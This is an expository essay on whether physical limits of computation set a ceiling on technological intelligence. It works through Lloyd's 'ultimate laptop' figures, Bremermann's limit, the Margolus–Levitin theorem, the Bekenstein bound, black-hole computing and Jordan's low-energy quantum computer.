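# Do the physical limits of computation set a ceiling on technological intelligence?

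## The question and the argument behind it

The physical limits of computation are upper bounds that the laws of nature place on how fast a piece of matter can process information and how much information it can hold. The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated that one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second on about 10^31 bits. The question is whether such limits also put a ceiling on the intelligence that any civilisation can reach through its technology. If they do, and a civilisation gets close to that ceiling within a few centuries, the rest of its history might bring only small improvements.

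Lloyd called his idealised machine the "ultimate laptop". He worked from constants of nature such as the speed of light and Planck's constant, without specifying how to build the machine, so the result does not depend on a particular technology. According to Science News' *Going to digital extremes*, he said the speed limit would apply equally to vacuum tubes, transistors or quarks. He also warned that nobody can guarantee computers will ever reach that limit.

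### Bits, operations, energy, entropy and temperature

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To store one, a machine needs something with two distinguishable states, such as a spot on a paper tape with or without a hole. Ten such spots have 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns. In general, a system with N distinguishable states can hold log2 N bits. This measure ignores what the information is worth, which matters when an argument draws conclusions about intelligence from quantities of information. *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* (Bekenstein and Schiffer, 1990) points out that one bit may be an unimportant digit of some number or the alarm that a patient's heart has stopped.

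An operation is one elementary logical step, such as NOT, which flips a bit, or AND, which takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. A machine that can perform these two operations and copy a bit can compute any logical function, so a count of such steps can serve as a common measure for all digital computers. Engineers often rate chips in floating-point operations instead, which are additions or multiplications of numbers in a format that allows fractions. Each of those consists of many elementary operations, so comparing the two counts requires a conversion.

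A computer's energy limits its speed. In quantum mechanics, the more energy a system has, the faster it can change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. One kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, by E = mc². In an ordinary computer, nearly all of this energy is in the mass of the atoms and isn't used for computing. Lloyd's figure assumes that all of it is used.

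Entropy limits memory. It measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in, given what an outsider knows about it (its energy and volume, say). If there are W arrangements, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. W arrangements can encode S / (k ln 2) bits, so the maximum entropy of a kilogram in a litre sets its maximum memory. According to Lloyd, the ultimate laptop is in one definite state at every moment, so its actual entropy is zero. The maximum entropy only gives the number of states available to it. A computer can therefore have a high maximum entropy without being disordered, even though entropy is usually described as a measure of disorder.

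Temperature measures how much energy a system must take in to gain a unit of entropy, so a hotter system has more energy per bit, and each bit can flip more often. The ultimate laptop, using its whole memory, would look like a plasma at about a billion degrees, with each bit flipping roughly 10^19 times per second. Erasing a bit also releases a minimum amount of heat, which increases with the temperature of the surroundings.

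An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the difference between two quantities' exponents gives the number of orders between them. Ten doublings make about three orders. Lloyd put the computers of his day at 10^10 operations per second, about forty orders below the ultimate laptop. Science News, writing about the same work, gave 10^13 for the best chips. Starting from the higher figure shortens the gap by three orders, which is too few to affect the argument for most purposes.

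### The argument in five premises

"Technological intelligence" here means the combined problem-solving power of a civilisation's minds and machines. The argument for a ceiling is as follows.

1. Physics limits what a finite system can compute.
2. A civilisation's resources are finite.
3. An intelligence's computing limits what it can achieve.

First conclusion: technological intelligence has a ceiling.

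4. A civilisation approaches the limits early in its history.
5. Gains near the limits are small.

Second conclusion: most of a long-lived civilisation's history brings only incremental progress.

Premise 1 assumes that information is physical. Landauer, in *Minimal Energy Requirements in Communication* (1996), held that information always has a physical representation, such as a mark on paper or a hole in a punched card. Bekenstein and Schiffer take it as an axiom that there is no disembodied information. If so, whatever limits matter also limits computing. Lloyd calculated his figure without a theory of quantum gravity, and new physics might change it, but the argument holds as long as some finite figure replaces it. Mathematics imposes further limits, which would hold for a machine of any speed. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) lists these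 separately from the physical limits and traces them to the work of Gödel, Turing and Chaitin on what no formal procedure can prove or compute.

Lloyd's speed limit applies per unit of energy, so doubling a computer's mass doubles its maximum speed. A civilisation that could keep adding matter forever would face no ceiling, so the argument needs Premise 2. Support for that premise has to come from cosmology. Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, argue that in a universe whose expansion is accelerating, any system can process only a finite amount of information over the entire future.

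Premise 3 requires only that computing be necessary for achievement, not that it be sufficient. A civilisation could waste all its operations and the ceiling would still apply. But the premise does rule out the possibility that better software could endlessly raise what a fixed machine achieves. In some domains, it clearly cannot. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives the example of checkers, which programmers have solved completely, so no further improvement in play is possible. However, the limit in that case came from the game rather than the hardware. It is much less clear whether open-ended work such as science resembles checkers, and Premise 3 looks like the most contestable step towards the first conclusion.

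Premise 4 is a claim about history that physics alone cannot establish. It requires growth to be fast compared with the lifetime of the civilisation and not to stall far below the limits. Lloyd calculated that if computers kept doubling in performance every two years, the rate he gives for Moore's law, they would close the gap of forty orders of magnitude in about 250 years, though he thought this highly unlikely. Krauss and Starkman calculate that no civilisation could sustain Moore's law for more than 600 years. Both periods are tiny compared with a history of a million years. But these calculations only show that growth at this pace cannot last long, and a civilisation might instead slow down after fifty years and improve gradually from then on.

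Premise 5 depends on how one measures a gain. A machine that runs at a tenth of its physical limit has only one order of magnitude left to gain on a scale of forty, but that order contains nine-tenths of the machine's maximum speed. The premise holds if the value of computing levels off or grows roughly with the number of orders of magnitude. If value instead grows in proportion to the amount of computing, the premise fails, because most of the gain comes in the last order of magnitude.

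Someone can accept the first conclusion and reject the second. The second conclusion describes a state close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls technological maturity, in which a civilisation has nearly all the capabilities it could feasibly obtain.

### Which ceiling, and how far away

A physical ceiling is the highest performance that the laws of physics allow with given resources. An effective ceiling is the lower level at which progress stalls because people lack materials, methods or data, or choose to stop. To reach 10^51 operations per second, the ultimate laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy and control the resulting billion-degree plasma, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. For ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimates an attainable rate of about 10^40 operations per second. If nobody ever learns to compute with such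 a plasma, the effective ceiling for a kilogram is 10^40 or something below it, at least eleven orders of magnitude below the physical ceiling.

A limit on operations per second also differs from a limit on the total number a system will ever perform. Lloyd considers a kilogram of matter compressed into a black hole. If black holes can compute at all, which is an open question, this one would run at the same 5 × 10^50 operations per second as the litre-sized machine, but it would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after some 10^32 operations. The kilogram of ordinary matter, at 10^40 operations per second, would pass that total within a hundred-millionth of a second and could then continue. For a civilisation that cares about what it gets done over its whole existence, the total may matter more than the rate.

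Finally, a ceiling can exist but be too distant to matter. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate the room left for AI in "effective compute", a measure that counts better software as if it were more hardware. Their rough total is 33 orders of magnitude if chips could use the Sun's entire energy output. A ceiling that high would satisfy the first conclusion but would not constrain anyone for a long time. They add that progress could slow well before then, for instance because of diminishing returns or regulation. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, is less sure that the room is large. He suggests that intelligence may have limits that emerge from its own complexity, much as primate brain size correlates with typical social group size, and he sees little reason why such limits must lie far beyond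 human intelligence. He doesn't estimate where they would lie, so his suggestion remains a possibility but is hardly yet evidence for a low ceiling.

### From Bremermann to Lloyd

Almost four decades before Lloyd, the Berkeley mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that no data-processing system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. By "processing" he meant sending bits through the channels inside the system, for example between a computer's memory and its arithmetic unit.

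Bremermann reasoned that a machine must represent information by some physical marker, and that the best use of a given energy is to divide it into the smallest units the machine can tell apart, each carrying one bit. The total energy available is at most mc², where m is the machine's mass. He took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that a measurement lasting a time t cannot resolve energies finer than h/t, where h is Planck's constant. Dividing the total energy by this smallest unit gives mc²t/h bits in the time t, or mc²/h bits per second.

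He then used this rate to calculate that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process no more than about 10^93 bits. By comparison, he cited an estimate of about 10^120 possible move sequences in chess. He inferred that faster machines alone would not overcome the difficulties researchers then had with theorem proving and pattern recognition.

Critics attacked Bremermann's derivation. One complaint Lloyd lists is that he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time, which does not restrict how quickly one can measure an energy. Bekenstein and Schiffer also report heavy criticism but judge that his result was "vindicated to some extent" by later work, because other arguments lead to a bound of the same form.

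In *Xenopsychology*, an article on alien psychology in the magazine *Analog*, Robert Freitas (1984) used Bremermann's limit to rank minds. He defined a brain's "sentience quotient" as the logarithm of I/M, where I is its information-processing rate in bits per second and M is its mass in kilograms. Each additional point means a tenfold increase in processing rate per kilogram.

| System | Freitas's basis | Sentience quotient |
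|---|---|---|
| Slowest conceivable brain | one bit in the age of the universe, with the mass of the universe | −70 |
| Venus flytrap | about 1 bit per second, 10 to 100 grams | about +1 |
| Cray I supercomputer | not stated | about +9 |
| Human | 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second in a neuron of 10^-10 kg | +13 |
| Superconducting electronics | 10^11 bits per second in a gate of 10^-12 kg | +23 |
| Physical maximum | Bremermann's mc²/h | +50 |

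The arithmetic is correct. A thousand bits per second divided by 10^-10 kg is 10^13, and mc²/h for one kilogram is 1.4 × 10^50. The human value is less certain. In an earlier manuscript, *Xenology*, Freitas (1979) put humans at about 10 instead of 13. He counted the connections between neurons and divided by 10,000 for redundancy and by the mass of the whole body. The two methods give results that differ by a factor of a thousand. The maximum is 50 in both, since it depends only on constants of nature.

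Another problem is that the quotient measures how efficiently nerve tissue handles information and leaves out most of what people mean by intelligence. Freitas found that all animals with neurons, from insects to mammals, score within a few points of humans, so a honeybee ranks close to a human being. He partly conceded the problem, writing that the quotient marks only a maximum potential and that a badly programmed or very small brain with a high score "could still be very stupid". His scale does set an upper limit on processing per kilogram, but deriving an upper limit on intelligence from it still requires Premise 3.

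Lloyd's calculation of 2000 replaced the disputed step. He used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin instead of Bremermann's reading of the uncertainty principle. The theorem gives the least time that a system of given average energy needs to reach a fully distinguishable state. The resulting rate for one kilogram is exactly four times mc²/h, which would move the top of Freitas's scale from 50.1 to 50.7. The closeness of the two results is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both men combined the same energy with the same constant, and Bremermann was counting transmitted bits while Lloyd was counting logical operations. Lloyd's calculation did give the speed limit a firmer basis. He also estimated a figure for memory from the entropy of hot radiation filling the litre.

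## Lloyd's ultimate laptop and how its figures are derived

Lloyd derived the speed of the ultimate laptop from a theorem about how fast a quantum system can change, and its memory from the entropy of hot radiation. He then calculated how both figures would change if the one-kilogram laptop were compressed until it became a black hole.

### The shortest time in which a system can change

To flip a bit, a machine must move from one physical state to another that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the first. In quantum mechanics, the overlap of two states is the probability that a test for one state comes out positive when the system is in the other. States with zero overlap are fully distinguishable, or "orthogonal". The maximum speed of a computer therefore seems to depend on how quickly a system's overlap with its starting state can fall to zero.

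An older limit uses the spread in a system's energy. A quantum system usually has no definite energy, so measurements on identical copies give a range of values, with an average E and a standard deviation ΔE. In the 1940s the Soviet physicists Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm proved that a system needs at least πħ/(2ΔE) seconds to become fully distinguishable from its starting state, where ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. *Quantum speed limits* (Deffner and Campbell, 2017) says this result gave the uncertainty relation between energy and time a sound basis, because it concerns how fast a system changes by itself. Critics had faulted Bremermann for reading the relation as a limit on measurement.

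The spread in energy alone cannot cap a computer's speed, because it can grow without limit while the average energy stays the same. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of having a million joules of energy and otherwise has none. Its average energy is one joule and its spread is about a thousand joules. Mandelstam and Tamm's formula gives this system a speed limit about a thousand times higher than that of a system with a spread of one joule. Yet it would hardly change at all, because it is very nearly in a state of definite energy, and such states do not change.

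In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin derived a limit from the average energy instead. An isolated system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy needs at least πħ/2E seconds, or h/4E, to reach a state fully distinguishable from its starting one. Both limits hold, so the longer minimum time applies.

The proof takes only a few lines, and Ng (2008), in *Spacetime foam*, reprints it in an appendix. One can write any quantum state as a combination of states that each have a definite energy. Let pₙ be the probability that a measurement finds the energy Eₙ, and set the lowest energy to zero so that no Eₙ is negative. Each component behaves like a clock hand turning at a rate proportional to its energy, so after a time t it has turned through the angle Eₙt/ħ. All the hands start out pointing the same way. The system reaches a fully distinguishable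 state when the hands, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. Their horizontal and vertical parts must then both add up to zero:

Σ pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) = 0 and Σ pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ) = 0

The rest relies on an inequality from trigonometry, which holds for every x that is zero or greater:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

We set x = Eₙt/ħ, multiply both sides by pₙ and add up over all the energies. The left side becomes the weighted sum of the cosines, which is zero. On the right, the probabilities add up to 1, the sum of pₙEₙ is the average energy E, and the weighted sum of the sines is zero. This leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), so t ≥ πħ/(2E).

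The two sides of the inequality are equal only at x = 0 and x = π. To reach the limit exactly, a system must therefore have just two possible energies, 0 and 2E, with equal probabilities. One hand then stands still while the other makes half a turn. Sönnerborn (2025), in *Systems that saturate the Margolus–Levitin quantum speed limit*, extends this to systems whose starting state is partly random, and finds that they too can occupy only two energy levels. Most physical processes involve more levels and run slower than the limit.

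A computer might use states that are only almost distinguishable, but it would gain little speed. By the general formula that Sönnerborn gives, tolerating an overlap of 1 per cent shortens the minimum time by about 12 per cent. Devices that store quantum information usually also have a highest possible energy. For these, *Quantum Speed Limit for States with a Bounded Energy Spectrum* (2022) adds a mirror-image limit, which depends on how far the average energy lies below the highest and can lower the maximum speed but never raise it. Adding energy to such a device therefore eventually stops making it faster.

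A more serious restriction is that the theorem assumes fixed energy levels. Sönnerborn notes that it does not in general extend to systems whose energy levels change over time, as they do when an engineer controls a quantum computer with outside fields. One can avoid this by counting the control equipment as part of the isolated system, but then E must include its energy too.

### From one logic gate to a kilogram

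To turn the theorem into a limit on computing, Lloyd treated each operation as a change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, a step that the physicist Stephen Jordan has since disputed. The simplest case is a NOT on a single quantum bit, or qubit. Suppose a field gives the qubit two energy levels. The state for 0 is an equal combination of both levels, and the state for 1 is the same combination with one sign reversed. Half a turn of the upper level's clock hand reverses that sign, which changes 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. This takes exactly πħ/2E seconds, so the operation runs at the limit. Lloyd points out that quantum computers that store bits in nuclear spins already flip them at this speed, although the energy involved is only the small interaction energy between a spin and a magnetic field.

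Other operations can run equally fast. The Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. If the first bit is 1 and the third starts at 0, the gate copies the second bit into the third. Since AND, NOT and copying are enough for any logical function, a computer needs only conditional flips, and each gate can perform them at a rate of 2E/πħ.

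A bit with an energy of one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), typical of a strong chemical bond, takes at least about 10^-15 seconds to flip. It can therefore flip up to about 10^15 times per second, the rate Lloyd gives for ordinary matter. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor dissipates about 10^-16 joules per operation. A gate with that energy could in principle flip 6 × 10^17 times per second, but processor clocks run at a few billion cycles per second, partly because each operation moves millions of electrons.

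A whole computer consists of many gates. If their energies are E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, they can perform at most 2E₁/πħ, 2E₂/πħ and 2E₃/πħ operations per second. The total is 2E/πħ, where E is the energy of all the gates together. For one kilogram, E = mc² = 8.9874 × 10^16 joules, so the maximum is

2 × (8.9874 × 10^16) / (π × 1.0545 × 10^-34) = 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second.

Dividing the same energy among more gates does not change this number. If two gates share the energy equally, each runs at half the rate of a single gate that has all of it. Parallel computing speeds up today's machines because each added processor uses additional energy. The ultimate laptop already uses all its energy, so its designer can only choose between a few fast gates and many slow ones.

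Lloyd's count is too high by a factor of two for some kinds of computation, a negligible difference on a scale of forty orders of magnitude. Margolus and Levitin show that a system switching between two states can reach the full rate, while one that passes through a long sequence of different states can reach only half of it. They use the lower rate for computers, which gives about 3 × 10^33 additional operations per second for each additional joule, compared with 6 × 10^33 from Lloyd's formula. Lloyd also applies the halved rate to operations that cycle through more than two states.

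More importantly, the theorem counts energy from the lowest level available to the system. By using the full mc², Lloyd assumes that this level is zero, so that the whole kilogram could turn into radiation. In every process observed so far, however, the total number of baryons (the class of particles that includes protons and neutrons) has stayed constant. If that rule is strict, the lowest-energy form of a kilogram of ordinary matter is roughly a kilogram of cold iron, which still contains about 99 per cent of the energy. The usable energy, and so the maximum speed, would then be at least a hundred times smaller. Lloyd sets the rule aside because a black hole can swallow baryons and evaporate into other particles. A kilogram made half of matter and half of antimatter would also avoid the problem, since the two can annihilate completely. Either way, 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second remains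 an upper bound, but ordinary matter may be unable to get near it.

### The memory of a litre of radiation

To calculate the laptop's memory, Lloyd needed the maximum entropy of this amount of energy in one litre. An exact answer would require a full theory of elementary particles and quantum gravity, so he borrowed a method from cosmologists, who use it for the early universe, and treated the contents as a gas of whatever particles the heat can produce. At this temperature, these are mostly photons. Electrons are about twenty times too heavy to count by his criterion, although he notes that the laptop comes close to producing them.

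A box of volume V filled with photons at temperature T contains the energy

E = π²V(kT)⁴ / 15ħ³c³.

An energy E of 8.99 × 10^16 joules in a volume V of 0.001 cubic metres gives a temperature T of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. The radiation's entropy is 4E/(3T), or 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2 converts this entropy to 2.13 × 10^31 bits.

Lloyd regards this as a lower bound on the maximum memory, because neutrinos, gravitons and any electrons that appear would add to it. These particles, and any that physicists discover later, would add little because the entropy grows only with the fourth root of the number of particle types. Ten thousand times as many types would give ten times as many bits.

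Memory also scales with the fourth root of the volume. Spreading the same energy over ten thousand litres would raise the memory tenfold and lower the temperature tenfold. *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015) concludes that a fixed amount of energy can store unlimited information if there is no limit on volume. The choice of one litre therefore affects the memory figure but not the speed figure, which depends only on the energy.

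Ordinary matter comes closer to the maximum memory than to the maximum speed. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and storing one bit on each would fall short of the ultimate laptop's memory by a factor of about two million. The kilogram of ordinary matter's speed of 10^40 operations per second falls short of the laptop's by more than ten orders of magnitude. Lloyd therefore expected the memory limit to be easier to approach. Moving data in and out would also be a problem, since a single channel running at 10^12 bits per second would need thousands of years to read even 10^23 bits.

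### Serial and parallel operation

Dividing the speed by the memory gives about 2.5 × 10^19 operations per bit per second, so each bit of the ultimate laptop flips once every 4 × 10^-20 seconds. Light takes about 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross the machine, which is roughly ten centimetres wide. In that time, each bit flips about 10^10 times.

Lloyd uses this ratio of crossing time to flip time to measure how parallel a computer must be. During one flip, light travels about 10^-11 metres, a tenth of the width of an atom, so a bit's next value can depend only on bits in its immediate neighbourhood. The machine therefore suits problems that split into a vast number of pieces with little communication between distant ones. In a serial problem, where each step needs the result of the one before, the ultimate laptop could complete only about 10^19 steps per second with its energy spread evenly, out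 of a nominal 10^50 operations.

The headline figure for operations per second is only a partial guide to intelligence, because two machines with the same figure can differ by many orders of magnitude in how fast they finish a long chain of reasoning. A designer who wants more serial speed can use fewer bits and put more energy into each, or can shrink the whole machine so that signals travel shorter distances, though gravity limits how small it can be.

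### The Bekenstein bound

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a system with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can have an entropy of at most

S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc.

In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, he describes how he arrived at the bound from thought experiments about black holes. If a box is lowered to the edge of a black hole and dropped in, the box's entropy vanishes from the outside world, but the black hole grows, and so does the black hole's entropy, which is proportional to its surface area. The smallest possible increase depends on the energy and size of the box. If the box could hold more entropy than the bound allows, total entropy would fall, violating the second law of thermodynamics. Newton's gravitational constant G cancels out in the derivation. *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) points out that G is absent from the formula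 and that black holes have exactly the maximum entropy.

Bekenstein reports that William Unruh and Robert Wald criticised the argument for leaving out the buoyancy of the box, since the quantum radiation around a black hole pushes up on objects lowered into it. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) treats the bound as a conjecture and points to a difficulty in defining its terms. The bound has counterexamples if E means only the energy inside a chosen region, because certain quantum effects can make that energy negative. If E instead means the energy of a complete system, as Bekenstein usually intended, it is unclear what sphere encloses that system. *The emergence of time* (2019) claims a rigorous general version, which avoids some of the trouble by counting entropy relative to that of empty space. The bound thus has good support in some precise forms, but applying it to an arbitrary region requires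 care.

A related limit depends only on a region's size, not its energy. Yurtsever (2019) states in *Fundamental limits on information processing from black-hole thermodynamics* that the entropy of a region cannot exceed that of the largest black hole that fits inside, which is kc³A/4ħG for a surface area A. Ng explains why by imagining a shell of matter falling onto a system that has not yet collapsed, with just enough energy to turn the whole region into a black hole. By the second law, the system cannot have had more entropy than the black hole that replaced it.

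For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, Bekenstein's formula limits memory to about 1.6 × 10^42 bits, and the limit from surface area is about 7 × 10^67. The hot radiation in Lloyd's laptop holds about eleven orders of magnitude fewer bits than Bekenstein's formula allows. This shortfall is linked to the laptop's parallelism, because in Lloyd's formulas the ratio of crossing time to flip time equals the Bekenstein bound divided by the memory, apart from a factor of about seven. A computer must therefore be highly parallel if its memory is far below the bound for its size, and serial if its memory reaches the bound.

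### Compressing the kilogram to a black hole

While the kilogram remains radiation, compressing it makes its computation more serial, but only slowly. Shrinking the radius tenfold cuts the ratio of crossing time to flip time by less than half. At a radius of 2Gm/c², or 1.485 × 10^-27 metres, the kilogram becomes a black hole. That radius is more than 500 billion times smaller than a proton's, and Lloyd says that no known technology could compress the kilogram that far.

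The speed stays the same, while the memory falls to 3.827 × 10^16 bits, about five thousand terabytes. Lloyd could state this number more precisely than the memory of the litre-sized machine because physicists have an exact formula for the entropy of a black hole. A black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound and so stores the most information for its size, but at one kilogram it stores much less than the same energy would in a larger box. The bound is proportional to the radius, so squeezing the kilogram from one litre to this size lowers the bound by a factor of 4 × 10^25.

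Each bit now flips about 1.4 × 10^34 times per second, or once every 7 × 10^-35 seconds. A signal takes 1.6 × 10^-35 seconds to travel round the horizon to the opposite side, so every bit can affect every other within a single flip, which makes the computation fully serial.

Ng derives the same quantities, leaving aside factors near one, from an argument about clocks. Quantum uncertainty makes a clock with little mass jitter, while a heavy clock distorts the space around it. Together, these effects limit how finely and for how long a clock of a given mass can measure time. If a black hole is treated as a clock that ticks once in the time light needs to go round it, its longest running time is the time it takes to evaporate, and the number of ticks matches its number of bits. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods rely on the same combination of quantum theory and general relativity,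 which nobody has tested at such small scales.

Lloyd calculates the lifetime of the one-kilogram black hole from the formula G²m³/3Cħc⁴, where C depends on how many species of particle the hole can emit as Hawking radiation. He puts C between 10^-3 and 10^-2 for ten to a hundred species. The upper value gives his lifetime of 10^-19 seconds, during which the hole could perform 10^32 operations.

Reilly and Lloyd use a different formula, 5120πG²M³/ħc⁴, which has no term for the number of particle species. It gives a lifetime of 8.4 × 10^-17 seconds and about 5 × 10^34 operations. This is the textbook result for a hole that radiates as a perfect black body and emits only photons, and it corresponds to C ≈ 2 × 10^-5 in the older formula. Leaving out heavy particles doesn't matter for a hole the mass of a star, because it is extremely cold. But a one-kilogram hole would have a temperature of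 about 10^23 kelvin, hot enough to emit every known kind of particle, and each additional kind makes it lose energy faster. The older formula's shorter lifetime is therefore more realistic here. Lloyd suspected that the true number of species at such temperatures is well above a hundred, so he regarded 10^32 operations as an upper bound.

| | Ordinary matter, 1 kg | Ultimate laptop, 1 kg | Black hole, 1 kg |
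|---|---|---|---|
| Size | about 1 litre | 1 litre | radius 1.485 × 10^-27 m |
| Operations per second | 10^40 | 5.4258 × 10^50 | 5.4258 × 10^50 |
| Memory in bits | 10^25 | 2.13 × 10^31 | 3.827 × 10^16 |
| Operations per bit per second | 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^34 |
| Time for a signal to cross | 3 × 10^-10 s | 3 × 10^-10 s | 1.6 × 10^-35 s |
| Crossing time ÷ flip time | 3 × 10^5 | 10^10 | 0.2 |
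| Temperature | low enough for atoms to survive | 5.87 × 10^8 K | 1.2 × 10^23 K |
| Lifetime | no limit from these formulas | no limit from these formulas | about 10^-19 s |
| Operations before it evaporates | – | – | about 10^32 |

The blank entries do not mean the laptop could run indefinitely at full speed, since it would also have to get rid of its waste heat. The black-hole column assumes that someone could program a black hole and read out the answer, which may be impossible.

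A black hole's lifetime grows with the cube of its mass, and its computing speed grows in proportion to its mass, so the total number of operations grows with the fourth power. With Lloyd's value of C, a black hole would need a mass of roughly 1,800 tonnes to survive for one second.

If matter is added to a one-litre spherical computer without increasing its size, it collapses into a black hole at about 4 × 10^25 kilograms, or seven times the mass of the Earth. By the same formulas, it could then perform at most 2 × 10^76 operations per second on 7 × 10^67 bits. Each bit would flip only about 300 million times per second, slower than the clock of an ordinary processor. Under Ng's general rule for this trade-off between the number of bits and the speed of each, the number of bits times the square of the rate per bit cannot exceed roughly c⁵/ħG, whatever the mass of the computer.

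This strengthens Premise 1, because physics limits the computing in a finite region even if the supply of matter is unlimited. The greatest mass that fits into a sphere without collapsing into a black hole is proportional to the sphere's radius, and so is the maximum number of operations per second. A computer with a thousand times the maximum speed of a one-litre computer would have to be a thousand times as wide, and signals would take a thousand times as long to cross it.

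## Whether the ultimate laptop figure is a real limit

Lloyd's speed limit combines the proven Margolus–Levitin theorem with the assumption that every logical operation takes the computer to a state fully distinguishable from the previous one. If a computer could perform many operations during one such change, a one-kilogram computer might exceed 5 × 10^50 operations per second. The attainable limit might instead be much lower, because nobody knows how to compute with matter in the state that Lloyd's figure requires.

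### Jordan's low-energy computer

Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, challenged this assumption by describing a quantum computer whose speed, relative to its energy, grows without limit as its program gets longer. The assumption seems plausible because each gate that changes a bit in a classical computer takes the machine to a distinguishable state, and most gates in a quantum computer come close to doing so. Timing also seems to support it. A system with a small spread in energy cannot do anything at a sharply defined moment, so if its gates followed each other too quickly, their order would become uncertain and the computation would fail.

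He adapted a design by Richard Feynman. The machine has data qubits and a row of clock qubits, exactly one of which is 1. The position of that 1 records how many steps of the program the machine has completed. Interactions between the qubits let the 1 hop along the row. When it hops forward to position 7, the seventh gate acts on the data, and when it hops back, the same interaction undoes the gate. The machine runs without outside control, so its energy levels stay fixed and the Margolus–Levitin theorem applies to it. The 1 moves along the row much as a free particle moves along a line.

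A quantum particle can occupy many positions at once, as a wave, and a broad wave can have very little energy. For a program of G gates, Jordan spreads the wave over about G positions and adds G idle gates, which do nothing, before the program and another G after it. The wave starts on the first set of idle gates and moves across the program to the last set, by which point the data qubits hold the finished answer. However large G is, the machine passes through essentially three fully distinguishable states, with the wave in the first, middle and last third of the row of gates.

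The machine stays within the theorem's limit on how quickly it can get from one of these states to the next. Doubling the length of the program cuts the energy to a quarter and makes the run four times as long, so energy multiplied by time does not change. But the machine performs twice as many gates during that run, so its speed only halves, and the ratio of speed to energy doubles.

The argument from timing fails as well. Midway through the run, the machine is in a combination of states that have completed different numbers of steps, so the time at which any one gate acts is very uncertain. The gates still act in order, because the 1 must pass position 6 to reach position 7. In an example with 2G idle gates at each end, Jordan calculates that a final measurement finds the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time. He also shows how to lay out the qubits on a flat surface so that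 only nearby ones interact.

### What restores a bound

Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited computing speed. In this design, only the ratio of speed to energy grows without limit, while the speed falls as the program gets longer. To raise the speed at constant energy, an engineer would have to strengthen the interactions between the qubits in proportion to G². Jordan leaves open whether another design could avoid this requirement, and whether such a machine could work reliably despite noise and imperfect parts.

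Jordan's ratio also leaves out the mass of the clock. He counts only energy above the machine's lowest level, whereas Lloyd counts all of the mass-energy. The basic design needs at least one clock qubit per gate, and Jordan can shorten the clock only by making more qubits interact at once. If each qubit is an atom, a longer program needs a heavier machine, and the mass-energy of even a hydrogen atom is roughly a hundred million times the energy of a strong chemical bond. His result therefore doesn't show how to build a one-kilogram computer that beats Lloyd's figure, although it does undermine the proof that no such computer can exist.

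Jordan suggests deriving a limit from qubit density and signal speed instead. A gate that acts on two qubits takes at least as long as a signal takes to travel between them. If a cubic metre can hold at most ρ qubits and signals travel no faster than v, neighbouring qubits are about ρ^(-1/3) metres apart, and a gate between them takes at least ρ^(-1/3)/v seconds. For two qubits picked at random from a machine with n qubits, the minimum time is longer by a factor of about n^(1/3).

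For the ultimate laptop, this rule gives almost the same figure as Lloyd's. With 2.13 × 10^31 bits in a litre, neighbouring bits are about 3.6 × 10^-12 metres apart, and light covers that distance in 1.2 × 10^-20 seconds. If all the bits work in pairs, they can perform at most about 9 × 10^50 operations per second. The two figures agree because the temperature of the radiation determines both the energy per bit and the distance between bits. Lloyd's figure therefore roughly holds even without the disputed assumption, provided that a kilogram in a litre can't hold many more bits than hot radiation does.

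Some unknown form of matter might hold more information. If it filled the Bekenstein bound of 1.6 × 10^42 bits, the same rule would allow about 3 × 10^65 operations per second, which is far higher but still finite. Jordan warns against trusting this kind of calculation where quantum gravity matters, because it may then be unclear what it means for two qubits to be in different places.

### Work on the speed limit since Lloyd

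Black hole theorists had noticed the gap between the theorem and the computing limit before Jordan published. In 2015 *Complexity, action, and black holes* described the limits on how fast a system can reach a distinguishable state as proved, and Lloyd's limit on the rate of computation as a conjecture. It also proposed a related conjecture, with the same formula, about how fast the number of gates needed to produce a system's state can grow.

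Later papers mostly support Jordan's criticism. *Complexity is Simple* (2017) argues that a quantum computer does not need to use fully distinguishable states, because each gate may change the state only slightly. It offers a much weaker limit than Lloyd's for such gates. The review *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2021) reports that some theoretical models of black holes violate the conjectured limit on the growth of complexity, and it lists whether any universal limit exists as an open question.

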